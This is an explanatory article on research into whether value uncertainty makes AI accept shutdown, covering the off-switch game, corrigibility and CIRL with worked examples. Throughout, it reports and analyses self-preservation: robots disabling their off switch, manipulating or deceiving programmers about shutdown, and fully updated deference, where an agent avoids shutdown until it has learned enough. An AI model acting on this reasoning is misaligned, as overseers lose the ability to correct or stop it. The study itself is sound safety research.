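# Objections to relying on value uncertainty to make AI accept shutdown, 2016–2018

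## Why uncertainty about values was expected to make AI accept shutdown

Value uncertainty is an agent's uncertainty about what it should be trying to achieve. A household robot may be unsure whether there is coffee in the cupboard, which is uncertainty about facts, and unsure how much its owner cares about coffee compared with a quiet kitchen, which is uncertainty about values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by four computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a machine has a reason to let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. Between 2016 and 2018, some of these researchers, and others, found conditions under which that reason weakens or disappears.

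### The shutdown problem

The proposal addresses a problem that arises from the standard theory of rational choice. In that theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that is uncertain what its actions will lead to calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

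A robot can have a reason to resist shutdown even if survival is not one of its goals. Suppose a robot has utility 1 if its owner gets coffee and 0 if she does not, and the only thing that can go wrong is that somebody switches it off on the way to the kitchen, which has a 10% chance of happening. Leaving the off switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling it first has an expected utility of 1, so the robot disables it. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro made the general argument that staying in operation is a means to almost any end. The example contradicts the claim, made by some people in the debate, that no AI would resist its off switch unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself.

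This matters because designers do not always write down the right goal. In a textbook example by Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley four, and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Anyone who notices will want to stop the robot, and explaining the mistake to it will not help. As Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility*, an agent that maximises a function U still has a reason to block a change to a different function U*, even after learning that its programmers meant to give it U*, because the change scores badly under U. It may even have a reason to deceive them about which function it is maximising. In a broader research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) treated mistakes in early AI systems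 as inevitable and made tolerance of programmer error a separate research problem.

*Corrigibility*, whose other authors are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, gave that problem its name. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work to prevent them. To get a version small enough to analyse, the paper imagines an agent that acts once, then observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, then acts again. The programmers have an ordinary utility function, which may contain errors, and a second function that rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine these into a single function that meets four conditions:

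1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.

The paper adds that the agent should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal, a requirement that rules out a machine that never does anything. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, omits this requirement and lists four conditions, while Nayebi (2026) lists five with it included.

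Conditions 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together. Suppose an agent expects utility 10 from its work if nobody presses the button and utility 2 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press it. The agent could soothe its programmers, which lowers the value of its work to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Honest work has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while soothing the programmers has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. Manipulation has the higher expected utility whenever the utility of shutting down is below 7.75.

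Too large a reward for shutdown causes the opposite problem, because the agent then tries to get itself shut down. If it can raise the chance of a button press to nine in ten by alarming its programmers, for the same loss of reward, it will do so once shutdown is worth more than 10.25. As the loss from manipulation shrinks, the two thresholds converge on 10, the value the agent would have got by carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove the general version of both results. The balance point led them to utility indifference, a design that compensates the agent for a shutdown so that it neither seeks nor avoids one. They had little hope that explicit penalties for deception would work, because an agent with a reason to deceive will search for a kind of deception that the penalty does not cover.

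### Learning a goal from a person

Indifference, even where it works, leaves an agent with no preference for keeping its off switch. The Berkeley group wanted to give the agent a positive reason to keep it, and drew on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. For example, a robot that sees someone go to the coffee machine every morning can infer that she values coffee without being told.

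Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning was not enough to make a robot helpful. A robot that adopted the reward function of a woman who wants coffee would want coffee for itself. It should instead have the fixed aim of getting her what she wants, and get better at this as it learns what that is. The ordinary method also assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach the robot. It would be better for her to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

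Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later writers also call an assistance game, is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which the human's reward function determines. The function depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ, and updates it to a posterior as it watches the human act.

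The paper illustrates this with office supplies. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She can make two items, and the robot then makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. If the robot's prior treats all values of θ as equally likely, 90 paperclips have an expected value of 45 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so without more information it makes the mixed batch. If it sees her make two paperclips and assumes that she makes whatever she values more, it concludes that θ is above one half. Its average estimate of θ rises to 0.75, and the expected value of 90 paperclips rises to 67.5.

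That inference can be wrong when the person knows the robot is watching her. Someone with θ = 0.51 only slightly prefers paperclips, so she values the 90 paperclips at 45.9 and the mixed batch at 50. She should make one paperclip and one staple. This lowers the value of the items she makes herself by 0.02, but it raises the value of what the robot makes by 4.1 if the robot infers that she has no strong preference. The shared payoff gives her a reason to teach the robot, so nobody has to build that behavior in.

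Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person and the robot can play optimally even if the robot's behaviour depends only on the state of the world and its current beliefs about θ. Once the robot has updated those beliefs on what the person has done, it can ignore the history of her actions. She can therefore influence such a robot only by physically changing the world or by changing its beliefs about θ. If her actions no longer change those beliefs, she can influence it only through physical changes.

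### A shutdown command as information

For example, a robot with an off switch has learned that its owner likes coffee, but it is unsure how she weighs coffee against quiet. It is about to run the grinder at six in the morning when she comes in and reaches for the switch. If the robot's goal were simply to maximise cups of coffee, she would be an obstacle. But if its goal is to maximise what she wants, and it does not know exactly what that is, her reaching for the switch is useful evidence, because she would probably not do so if grinding now were a good idea by her own standards. Switching off then serves the robot's own goal better, and a robot that had disabled the switch beforehand would have lost this information.

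By the same reasoning, the robot need not treat every interruption alike. When a person switches it off, the robot learns about its goal because her choice depends on what she wants. Lightning could also cut the power, but it strikes whether or not she wants the coffee, so it teaches the robot nothing about its goal and the robot still has reason to protect itself. In a simplified game with a perfectly rational human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does better by bypassing her than by letting her decide.

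Uncertainty alone would not produce this result. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function may as well maximise the average of the candidate functions, and it will then behave exactly like an agent with a fixed goal. In the grinder example, the robot gains from the off switch because a well-informed person stands next to the switch and might still tell the robot something. "The Off-Switch Game" says that the robot's incentive to leave the decision to the human requires both uncertainty about her preferences and the assumption that she is good at acting on them.

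The objections therefore concern two separate questions. One is what happens when the agent learns enough. Each observation of people reduces its uncertainty about their values, and so weakens its reason to defer to them. An agent that can foresee this could avoid shutdown, study people until it has learned what it can, and then act on what it has learned. *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky's article on the explanatory website Arbital, makes this its central argument, which does not require the agent to make any mistake in its reasoning.

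Another problem arises when the agent models humans or their values wrongly. Learning can only move probability among the hypotheses that the prior contains. Carey studies agents whose programmers have made an error, such as a wrong sign in the reward function. Such an agent may read a person's instructions carefully and still ignore her order to stop. Soares and colleagues had already sketched a cruder case, in which an agent must maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans but is unsure what provides it. The programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them. Its uncertainty doesn't help because the programmers object to its rule for deciding what counts as good, and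 it has no doubts about that rule.

An agent with a perfect model of people might eventually need nothing more from them. If it is nearly certain what someone wants and correctly expects her to make mistakes, it has a reason to overrule her. An agent with a bad model might go wrong while it is still very uncertain. For example, if it thinks she is more reliable than she is, it will draw false conclusions from her actions.

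### The order of publication

The sketch about drugs is older than the proposal it seems to answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked, announced the release of *Corrigibility* on 18 October 2014 in *New paper* (2014), ahead of the January 2015 workshop in Austin, Texas, for which it was written. *Corrigibility* already described uncertainty about utility functions as unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility. The CIRL paper appeared in June 2016. *The Off-Switch Game* followed later that year and was published in the proceedings of a large AI conference in 2017.

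The first somewhat critical follow-up came partly from the same group. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (May 2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly, and that errors in the model easily disrupt both its obedience and its usefulness. Tobias Wängberg and co-authors published a game-theoretic analysis of the off-switch game the same year. MIRI's September 2017 newsletter listed Carey's paper, which MIRI had introduced in *New paper* as a response to *The Off-Switch Game*. In February 2018, MIRI reported having presented the conference version at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

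Yudkowsky's page is undated. He writes there that "as of 2017" nobody had made a formal proposal of the kind he calls for that critics didn't immediately shoot down, so he probably wrote or revised that passage in 2017. Carey does not cite the page, but his reference list is so short that the omission proves little. Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) presents the page as MIRI's reply to Russell's research group at Berkeley, which fits the page's explicit discussion of inverse reinforcement learning. That account is probably incomplete, because a note on Arbital traces the problem to an earlier attempt to find an alternative to utility indifference. The objection may well predate the Berkeley proposal.

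## How the off-switch game derives deference from uncertainty

### The moves and the payoffs

The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a human, and lasts at most two moves. The robot is considering a single action, a, such as running the coffee grinder at six in the morning, and U_a is the action's value to the human. The game is a small case of CIRL, so the human's preferences determine the payoff that both players receive, and only she knows U_a. The robot has a probability distribution over U_a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human cannot write down her utility function correctly and give it to the robot, so the robot starts the game with some uncertainty.

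The robot moves first and has three options. It can do action a immediately, which covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. It can tell her that it would like to do a and wait for her answer, written w(a) in the paper. Or it can switch itself off. The human chooses only if the robot waits, and then she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Shutdown has a value of 0, so a positive U_a means the action is better for her than shutdown.

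| Robot's move | She would allow the action | She would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once (a) | U_a | U_a |
| Proposes and waits (w(a)) | U_a | 0 |
| Switches itself off (s) | 0 | 0 |

In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains that the third option, which lets the robot switch itself off, is there to exclude robots whose goal is, in effect, to be off. If only the human could turn it off, such a robot would wait for her to do so, and the game could reward the wrong design. With the third option, the robot would switch itself off instead, and the analysis would show this.

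In game theory, U_a is called the human's "type". It is drawn at random from a known distribution, and only she learns its value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and co-authors, identifies this as the Harsanyi transformation, a standard device for analysing games in which a player does not know the payoffs. The original game takes the robot's belief as given. The thesis adds an earlier round in which the human reveals part of what she wants to the robot, for example by giving it an incomplete statement of its objective. The robot then faces the three options with whatever uncertainty is left.

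### The incentive to wait

Whether the robot waits depends on what it expects her to do. Let π(U_a) be the probability that she allows the action when its value to her is U_a. Waiting then has an expected value of E[π(U_a)·U_a], where E denotes the average over the robot's belief. If the robot does not wait, it can get E[U_a] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, and it would take the larger. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference:

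Δ = E[π(U_a)·U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

If Δ is positive, the robot strictly prefers to leave the decision to the human, but if Δ is negative, it does better by acting without asking her or by turning itself off.

The paper's first result, Theorem 1, assumes a rational human, who allows the action whenever U_a is zero or more and switches the robot off whenever U_a is negative. With such a human, Δ is never negative, so keeping the off switch is never a mistake. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good for the human and some to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best move.

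The proof compares waiting with each alternative. Waiting gives a different result from acting at once only when U_a is negative, because the human then switches the robot off and the outcome is 0 instead of a loss. The advantage of waiting over acting is therefore the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average size of the harm. Waiting gives a different result from the robot switching itself off only when U_a is positive, because she then lets the robot do something useful. The advantage over switching off is the probability that the action is beneficial multiplied by the average benefit. Δ is the smaller of these two products, so it is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks both kinds of outcome are possible.

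The condition in the second part concerns the sign of U_a. A robot that thinks the action is worth either 5 or 50 to her may be very unsure how much she wants it, but is certain that she wants it. If she is rational, the robot gains nothing by waiting for her decision, so Δ is 0.

### The grinder in numbers

Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.8 that grinding coffee now is worth +10 to its owner and with probability 0.2 that it is worth −20, because she would rather have quiet. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, a rational owner allows the grinding in the first case and switches the robot off in the second, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. So Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. Although the robot expects grinding to be worthwhile on balance, letting her decide doubles its expected payoff.

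The incentive changes as the robot becomes more or less confident:

| Probability that grinding is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At 0.99 the robot still prefers to wait, as Theorem 1 requires, but it gains only 0.2. At certainty it gains nothing. Theorem 1 on its own does not distinguish a robot that gains 4 by waiting from one that gains 0.2, although a much smaller disturbance would change the second robot's decision.

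The incentive Δ peaks at a probability of two thirds, where acting and switching off look equally good to the robot. At one half, the robot is less sure which case it is in, but Δ is lower because the average value of grinding has fallen to −5. Switching off is now better than acting, so waiting has to beat switching off. The paper's general message that a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to keep its off switch therefore needs the qualification that the average stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a robot whose belief is a normal distribution (a bell curve). With a rational human, Δ rises as the curve widens and falls as its mean moves away from zero.

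### Why a person differs from a bolt of lightning

"The Off-Switch Game" describes Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value for someone who will use it well. A person who learns something before choosing can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so on average the information cannot leave her worse off. In the off-switch game, the human's answer reveals whether U_a is positive or negative. If the robot could learn this by some other means, it would act if U_a were positive and switch itself off if U_a were negative. A rational human produces the same result by allowing the action or pressing the switch. Δ is the value of her answer to the robot, and in the grinder example the robot should be willing to give up as much as 4 units to get that answer.

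The analogy depends on the assumptions of the decision-theoretic result. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it will learn our actual preferences. The robot in the game has neither problem, because it maximises expected utility and knows that a rational human's answer is always right.

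Suppose the owner is out and lightning has a 20% chance of cutting the robot's power while it waits. The robot will lose power as often as the rational owner would have switched it off, but independently of U_a. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 the robot gets by acting at once. Its incentive to wait is therefore −0.8, compared with +4 when the owner is there to decide.

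The same calculation holds for any switch-off that happens at random. If the robot gets to act with probability p regardless of the action's value, waiting yields p times E[U_a]. That can never exceed the larger of E[U_a] and 0, so the robot is at best indifferent to waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to explain why Soares and colleagues, in their earlier work on the shutdown problem, could make an agent at best indifferent to its off switch. In their reading, the earlier model treats the button press as a chance event with a fixed probability, unrelated to whether the agent's plan is any good, which gives the agent no reason to defer to its programmers.

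### A robot that is certain

Corollary 1 deals with a robot that has no uncertainty at all about U_a. The result follows from the definition of Δ. Suppose first that the robot is sure the action is worth some positive amount u. Acting at once gets u. Waiting gets u only if she allows the action, which happens with probability π, so

Δ = πu − u = −u(1 − π).

Now suppose the robot is sure that u is negative. Its best alternative is to switch itself off and get 0. Waiting gets u if she wrongly allows the action, so

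Δ = πu.

Neither expression can be above zero, and each equals zero only if she is certain to make the right decision. A robot that is sure of the answer is therefore indifferent about asking a rational human and prefers not to ask anyone who may get it wrong. If grinding is certainly worth 10 and there is a 5% chance that the owner will switch the robot off by mistake, Δ is −0.5 and the robot goes ahead without asking her. If grinding is certainly worth −20 to her and there is a 5% chance that she will allow it by mistake, Δ is −1 and the robot turns itself off without asking her.

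The 2017 paper swaps the formulas for harmful and beneficial actions, but the 2021 thesis has them in the right order. The corollary is correct in stating that waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational, provided that "optimal" includes ties. If the robot is certain of one value of U_a, the human only has to decide correctly for that value for waiting to be optimal.

Being certain of U_a requires more than knowing the owner's utility function. A robot could know that function perfectly and still be unsure of U_a, because the owner may know something about the world that it does not. For example, it may know exactly how she weighs coffee against noise but not know that a guest is asleep in the next room. A footnote in the paper uses this point to explain why even a robot with perfect knowledge of human values might need an off switch. Δ depends only on the robot's distribution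 over U_a, regardless of whether the uncertainty is about the owner's values or about the world.

### A human who sometimes errs

People do not always press the right button, and the paper's second theorem allows for that. It uses a noisily rational human, who usually picks the better option but sometimes errs, mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β)),

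where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 2, she lets through an action worth −2 about 27% of the time, but one worth −20 only about once in 22,000 times. As β grows, her choices approach the toss of a coin.

This model is somewhat plausible because small differences are hard to judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a similar model, in which the human compares risotto recipes with different amounts of butter and chooses almost at random between two that taste nearly the same to her. The robot learns her taste from a list of such comparisons, which gives it an approximately normal belief about how a new recipe compares with her best one. The paper proves the earlier results again in this richer setting and shows that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

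The effect of her mistakes is easiest to see if we split Δ into a loss and a gain. The loss is what the robot would lose if she switched it off, or allowed it to act, just as often as she does now but at random. The gain is what it gets because her choices are correlated with U_a. In the grinder example with a rational owner, the loss is 0.8, the same as from lightning, and the gain is 4.8, so Δ is again 4.

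Theorem 2 gives this split for a robot whose belief is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is a correction, an event in which the human overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would otherwise act, and a correction means the human switches it off. If μ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, and a correction means the human lets it go ahead. |μ|Pr(C) is the probability of a correction times how much better the robot's best guess seems than the alternative. It is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random.

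In the other term, π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely she is to allow an action when its value to her rises a little. Averaged over the robot's belief, this slope is a rough measure of her rationality. The average is multiplied by σ², the variance of the belief, because her sensitivity to U_a helps little if the robot already knows roughly what U_a is. The formula comes from a property of the normal distribution: the covariance between a normal variable and a function of it equals the variance times the average slope of the function. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to block the better actions, waiting is never the best move.

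For a noisily rational human, the average slope equals E[π(1 − π)] divided by β. It can be small because she is so predictable that the robot learns nothing new from her answer, for example if she nearly always switches it off. It can also be small because β is large, in which case her answers vary but depend little on what she wants.

Suppose the robot's belief is normal, with the same mean (4) and standard deviation (12) as in the grinder example. With a rational human, the first term is about 4.53 and the second about 1.48, so Δ is 3.05. With β = 2, the terms become 4.36 and 1.50, and Δ falls only to 2.86, because the human makes most of her mistakes when her options differ little in value.

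"The Off-Switch Game" illustrates the opposite case with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and says it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether anything is wrong with its driving. The paper adds that this argument rests on the toddler's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

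The car might believe that driving on is worth 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and model the toddler with β = 10. The toddler would then stop the car on about 27% of trips. These random stops lose about 2.7 per trip on average, while the information in the toddler's choices is worth only about 0.08. Δ is therefore about −2.6, and the car is right to ignore the switch. With a perfectly rational adult in the seat, Theorem 1 guarantees that the same car has a positive incentive to wait. But the incentive is only about one ten-millionth of a unit, because the car is so confident that driving on is right.

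When μ is 0, the second term disappears. The robot then has no best guess for the human to override, so waiting is optimal however error-prone she is, as long as her choices bear some relation to what she wants. When μ is further from 0, the robot waits only if the variance of its belief is large enough, or her judgement good enough, to outweigh the expected loss from her mistaken corrections. Wängberg and co-authors later called the normal belief and this pattern of mistakes unrealistic, and their analysis allows arbitrary human error.

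### The cost of extra uncertainty

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might try to add as much of it as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a company that sells robots to customers it has never met. The company knows from market research how much customers in general value the action, and each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of her own preference. The company could program the robot to treat these indications as less reliable than they are. The robot would then stay more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which would increase its incentive to defer.

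The paper calculates how this affects the robot's value to its customers. That value peaks when the robot's belief has the same spread as the true posterior, the belief it would reach by weighing the evidence correctly. Beyond this point, more uncertainty increases Δ but reduces the value. The paper concludes that letting people turn a system off is likely to make it less valuable.

With a rational human and only one possible action, the extra doubt would do no harm, because the robot would wait for her in any case. It can lower the average result when the robot has to choose what to propose. Suppose the robot can make coffee or tea, the right drink is worth +10 and the wrong one −20, and the owner has made a remark that identifies the right drink with probability 0.8. A robot that gives the remark its correct weight proposes the right drink 80% of the time. The owner vetoes the wrong proposals,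 so the average result is 8. If the designer instead makes the robot treat the remark as worthless, it picks a drink at random, is right half the time, and produces an average of 5. Its incentive to wait rises from 4 to 5, which makes it safer by that measure but less useful to its owner.

If there are ten drinks on the menu and the remark is as reliable as before, the robot that ignores the remark proposes the right drink only a tenth of the time. The average result drops to 1, because a veto can stop a bad proposal but can't turn it into a good one. "The Off-Switch Game" finds the same pattern in its own calculations. As the number of actions grows, a designer who wants to guarantee a minimum incentive to wait has to give up more value to get it. The paper therefore predicts that incentives for human oversight will be harder to create as decisions become more complex. An agent will be difficult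 to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it has too little confidence.

The right amount of uncertainty is therefore the amount the evidence supports. The designer cannot choose a level for safety alone, because the evidence also determines how useful the robot can be.

### The authors' claims and open questions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the game as an abstract model of more complicated situations, comparable to the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the most extreme, they suggested, the two players could represent the human race and all AI systems combined. They expected the central idea to carry over to such cases, but their theorems cover a single decision about a single proposal. They concluded that systems uncertain about their utility function are a promising area for research on safe and effective AI. They did not claim to have shown that such a system would always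 accept shutdown, and the robots in Corollary 1 and the toddler example would not.

"The Off-Switch Game" also lists complications that its model leaves out. Disabling the switch might have a downside for the robot, the human might be unsure what the robot is planning, and there might be a second human. The paper proposes future work on robots that face a sequence of decisions, the effects of errors in the robot's model, and robot policies that work for a whole class of human behaviour. It also acknowledges that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about its objective in this model, and that other sources might change its incentives. Another version of the paper mentions the robot's possible incentive to manipulate the human's answer. It suggests that the close link with the value of information should prevent this, since misleading the human would make her answer less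 useful as evidence, but it leaves the question for later work.

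## What changes when the human sometimes decides wrongly

Theorem 2 covers an erring human only if the robot's belief is a bell curve and her mistakes are rare when much is at stake. In June 2017, Tobias Wängberg and Mikael Böörs of Linköping University, with Elliot Catt, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, tried to drop both assumptions. Their paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, works out when a robot of this kind will defer, and suggests that understanding this may be important for building safe AI. It does not reject the Berkeley approach.

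The paper gives two reasons why a person might decide wrongly. Her preferences may be inconsistent, or she may be unable to process the available data in time, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. A robot may be more consistent and much faster than she is but still know less about what she wants.

### An erring human as a rational player

Game theory studies players who each choose what is best by their own standards. The noisily rational human in the original off-switch game instead follows a fixed curve that gives the probability of her allowing each action, and she sometimes makes mistakes. For this reason, Wängberg and co-authors call the original analysis "not fully game-theoretic".

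Their remedy is to replace a person who sometimes errs with one who never errs but whose goal is random. Suppose the coffee drinker decides correctly 90% of the time. In the rewritten game, she always chooses correctly for her goal, which is to maximise her true utility function u with probability 0.9 and its opposite, −u, with probability 0.1. Because she has only two buttons, pressing the worse one by mistake has the same result as pressing it on purpose.

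Game theorists represent chance events as choices by a fictitious player called "Nature". The Harsanyi transformation already lets Nature choose the action's value, U_a, at the start of the game. The paper applies the transformation again so that Nature also randomly chooses whether the human's goal is to maximise u or −u. The robot moves without seeing either choice.

What each player should do, once Nature has chosen, depends only on whether the action is good or bad for the human. The paper therefore groups all the good actions together and all the bad ones together, which leaves four subgames. With values scaled to 1 and −1, the robot's payoffs are:

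| Nature's choice | Robot acts | Robot waits | Robot switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action, human decides rightly | 1 | 1 (she allows it) | 0 |
| Good action, human decides wrongly | 1 | 0 (she stops it) | 0 |
| Bad action, human decides rightly | −1 | 0 (she stops it) | 0 |
| Bad action, human decides wrongly | −1 | −1 (she allows it) | 0 |

In every row, the robot could do at least as well by acting or switching itself off as by waiting. As in the original game, it has a reason to wait only if it does not know whether the action is good.

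When the human maximises −u, her payoff is the opposite of the robot's, so the paper treats those subgames as zero-sum and the whole game as non-cooperative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had treated the game as cooperative. The paper justifies the change by pointing out that a robot whose only purpose is to serve a human can still disagree with her about what is good for her.

This relabelling does not affect the robot's calculation. The robot still maximises u, and it only needs to know how often she will let good and bad actions through. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) keep the word "game" but treat the robot as the only decision-maker, with the human as a probability in its calculation. Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who minimises her own utility is a counterintuitive model of irrationality. The description is counterintuitive, but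 with two buttons it does not change the result.

### Five numbers that settle the choice

According to the paper, the robot's choice depends on five statistics. In simpler notation than the original, they are:

- p, the probability that the action is good for the human (worth zero or more);
- r₊, the probability that she decides rightly if the action is good, which means allowing it;
- r₋, the probability that she decides rightly if the action is bad, which means stopping it;
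- e₊, the average value of the action if it is good;
- e₋, the average value of the action if it is bad, which is a negative number.

If the robot acts without asking, it gets the good and the bad outcomes in proportion to their probabilities:

Value of acting = p·e₊ + (1 − p)·e₋

If it waits, a good action goes ahead with probability r₊. A bad action goes ahead only if she fails to stop it, which has probability 1 − r₋:

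Value of waiting = p·r₊·e₊ + (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·e₋

Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of acting leaves p·(1 − r₊)·e₊ + (1 − p)·r₋·e₋. The first part is the expected gain from good actions that she would wrongly stop. The second part is negative, and is the expected loss from bad actions that she would rightly stop. Acting beats waiting when the gain is larger than the loss:

p·(1 − r₊)·e₊ > (1 − p)·r₋·|e₋|

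The robot can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. Waiting is better than this when the expected gain from the good actions she would allow exceeds the expected loss from the bad ones she would allow, that is, when p·r₊·e₊ > (1 − p)·(1 − r₋)·|e₋|.

The formulas for waiting and for comparing it with acting are corrected here because the preprint of 12 June 2017 contains two slips. One is in its main result, Theorem 9, which multiplies the value of bad actions by r₋, the probability that the human would stop them, although the robot suffers the loss only if the human allows them. The theorem's proof and the explanation that follows it both use the correct probability.

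Corollary 10 in the preprint compares acting with waiting and gives the condition for acting as −p·r₊·e₊ + (1 − p)·r₋·e₋ > 0. Since e₋ is negative, neither term can be positive, so the condition can never hold. The robot would never have a reason to bypass the human, even if she always pressed the wrong button. In the proof, the term p·e₊ appears between the second and third lines without explanation. The algebra after that point is right, and adding p·e₊ to the left side of the printed condition gives the corrected one.

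Extreme cases confirm the corrections. In the coffee grinder example, grinding has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the owner and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. If she is always right, the corrected formula gives waiting a value of 8, which agrees with Theorem 1. The printed formula gives 4, the same as acting at once, which would mean that the robot gains nothing from a perfect judge. If she is always wrong, she stops every good action and allows every bad one, so the corrected value is 0.2 × (−20) = −4, but the printed formula gives 0. The two formulas agree if she stops half of the bad actions, because r₋ and 1 − r₋ are then equal.

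Separate statistics for good and bad actions also show that two kinds of human error have different effects. Suppose the owner never stops a good action but lets one bad action in five go ahead. This leniency reduces the incentive to wait, from 4 to 3.2 at a probability of 0.8 that grinding is good. But the left side of the corrected condition is zero, so the robot never gains by bypassing her, however confident it is. Now suppose she stops every bad action but also one good action in five. These false alarms give a confident robot a reason to disable its switch. At a probability of 0.99 that grinding is good, waiting is worth only 7.92, compared with 9.7 for acting.

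The paper claims to cover any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Its five statistics are not quite enough for that, because the human's chance of making a mistake may depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she wrongly stops all the actions worth 1 but none of those worth 19. She stops half of the good actions, and good actions are worth 10 on average, so the formula gives a loss of 5 per good action, when the actual loss is 0.5. If the action is good with probability 0.8, and she always stops the bad ones, which are worth −20, the formula gives waiting and acting the same value, although waiting is actually worth 3.6 more.

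The proof mistakenly uses the average value of all good actions instead of the average value of the good actions the human allows. This error makes no difference if the human's error rate is the same for all good actions and the same for all bad ones, as in the grinder example, which has only one possible good value and one possible bad value. For a noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, the five statistics understate the robot's incentive to wait.

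### An owner who errs one time in ten

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether grinding would be good or bad for her. If the robot waits, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 = 9 when grinding is good and 0.1 × (−20) = −2 when it is bad, so the value of waiting is 9p − 2(1 − p).

| Probability that grinding is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting, owner always right | Waiting, owner errs 10% of the time | Δ with the erring owner |
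|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 18/19 (about 0.947) | 8.42 | 9.47 | 8.42 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | −1 |

If the robot believes the grinding is good with probability 0.8, the owner's mistakes reduce its incentive to wait from 4 to 2.8, so it still asks her. At 0.99, they reduce the incentive from 0.2 to −0.81, so it doesn't ask her. The incentive is negative above 18/19 because the robot then expects to lose more from her stopping good grinding than it gains from her stopping bad grinding.

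A robot that learns can pass this point quickly. If the probability that grinding is good is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. Suppose the robot sees the owner grind coffee herself early one morning, and this is three times as likely if she likes grinding at that hour as if she does not. The odds rise to 12 to 1, and the robot still asks. If it sees her do this again another morning, and the two observations count as independent evidence, the odds rise to 36 to 1 and it stops asking.

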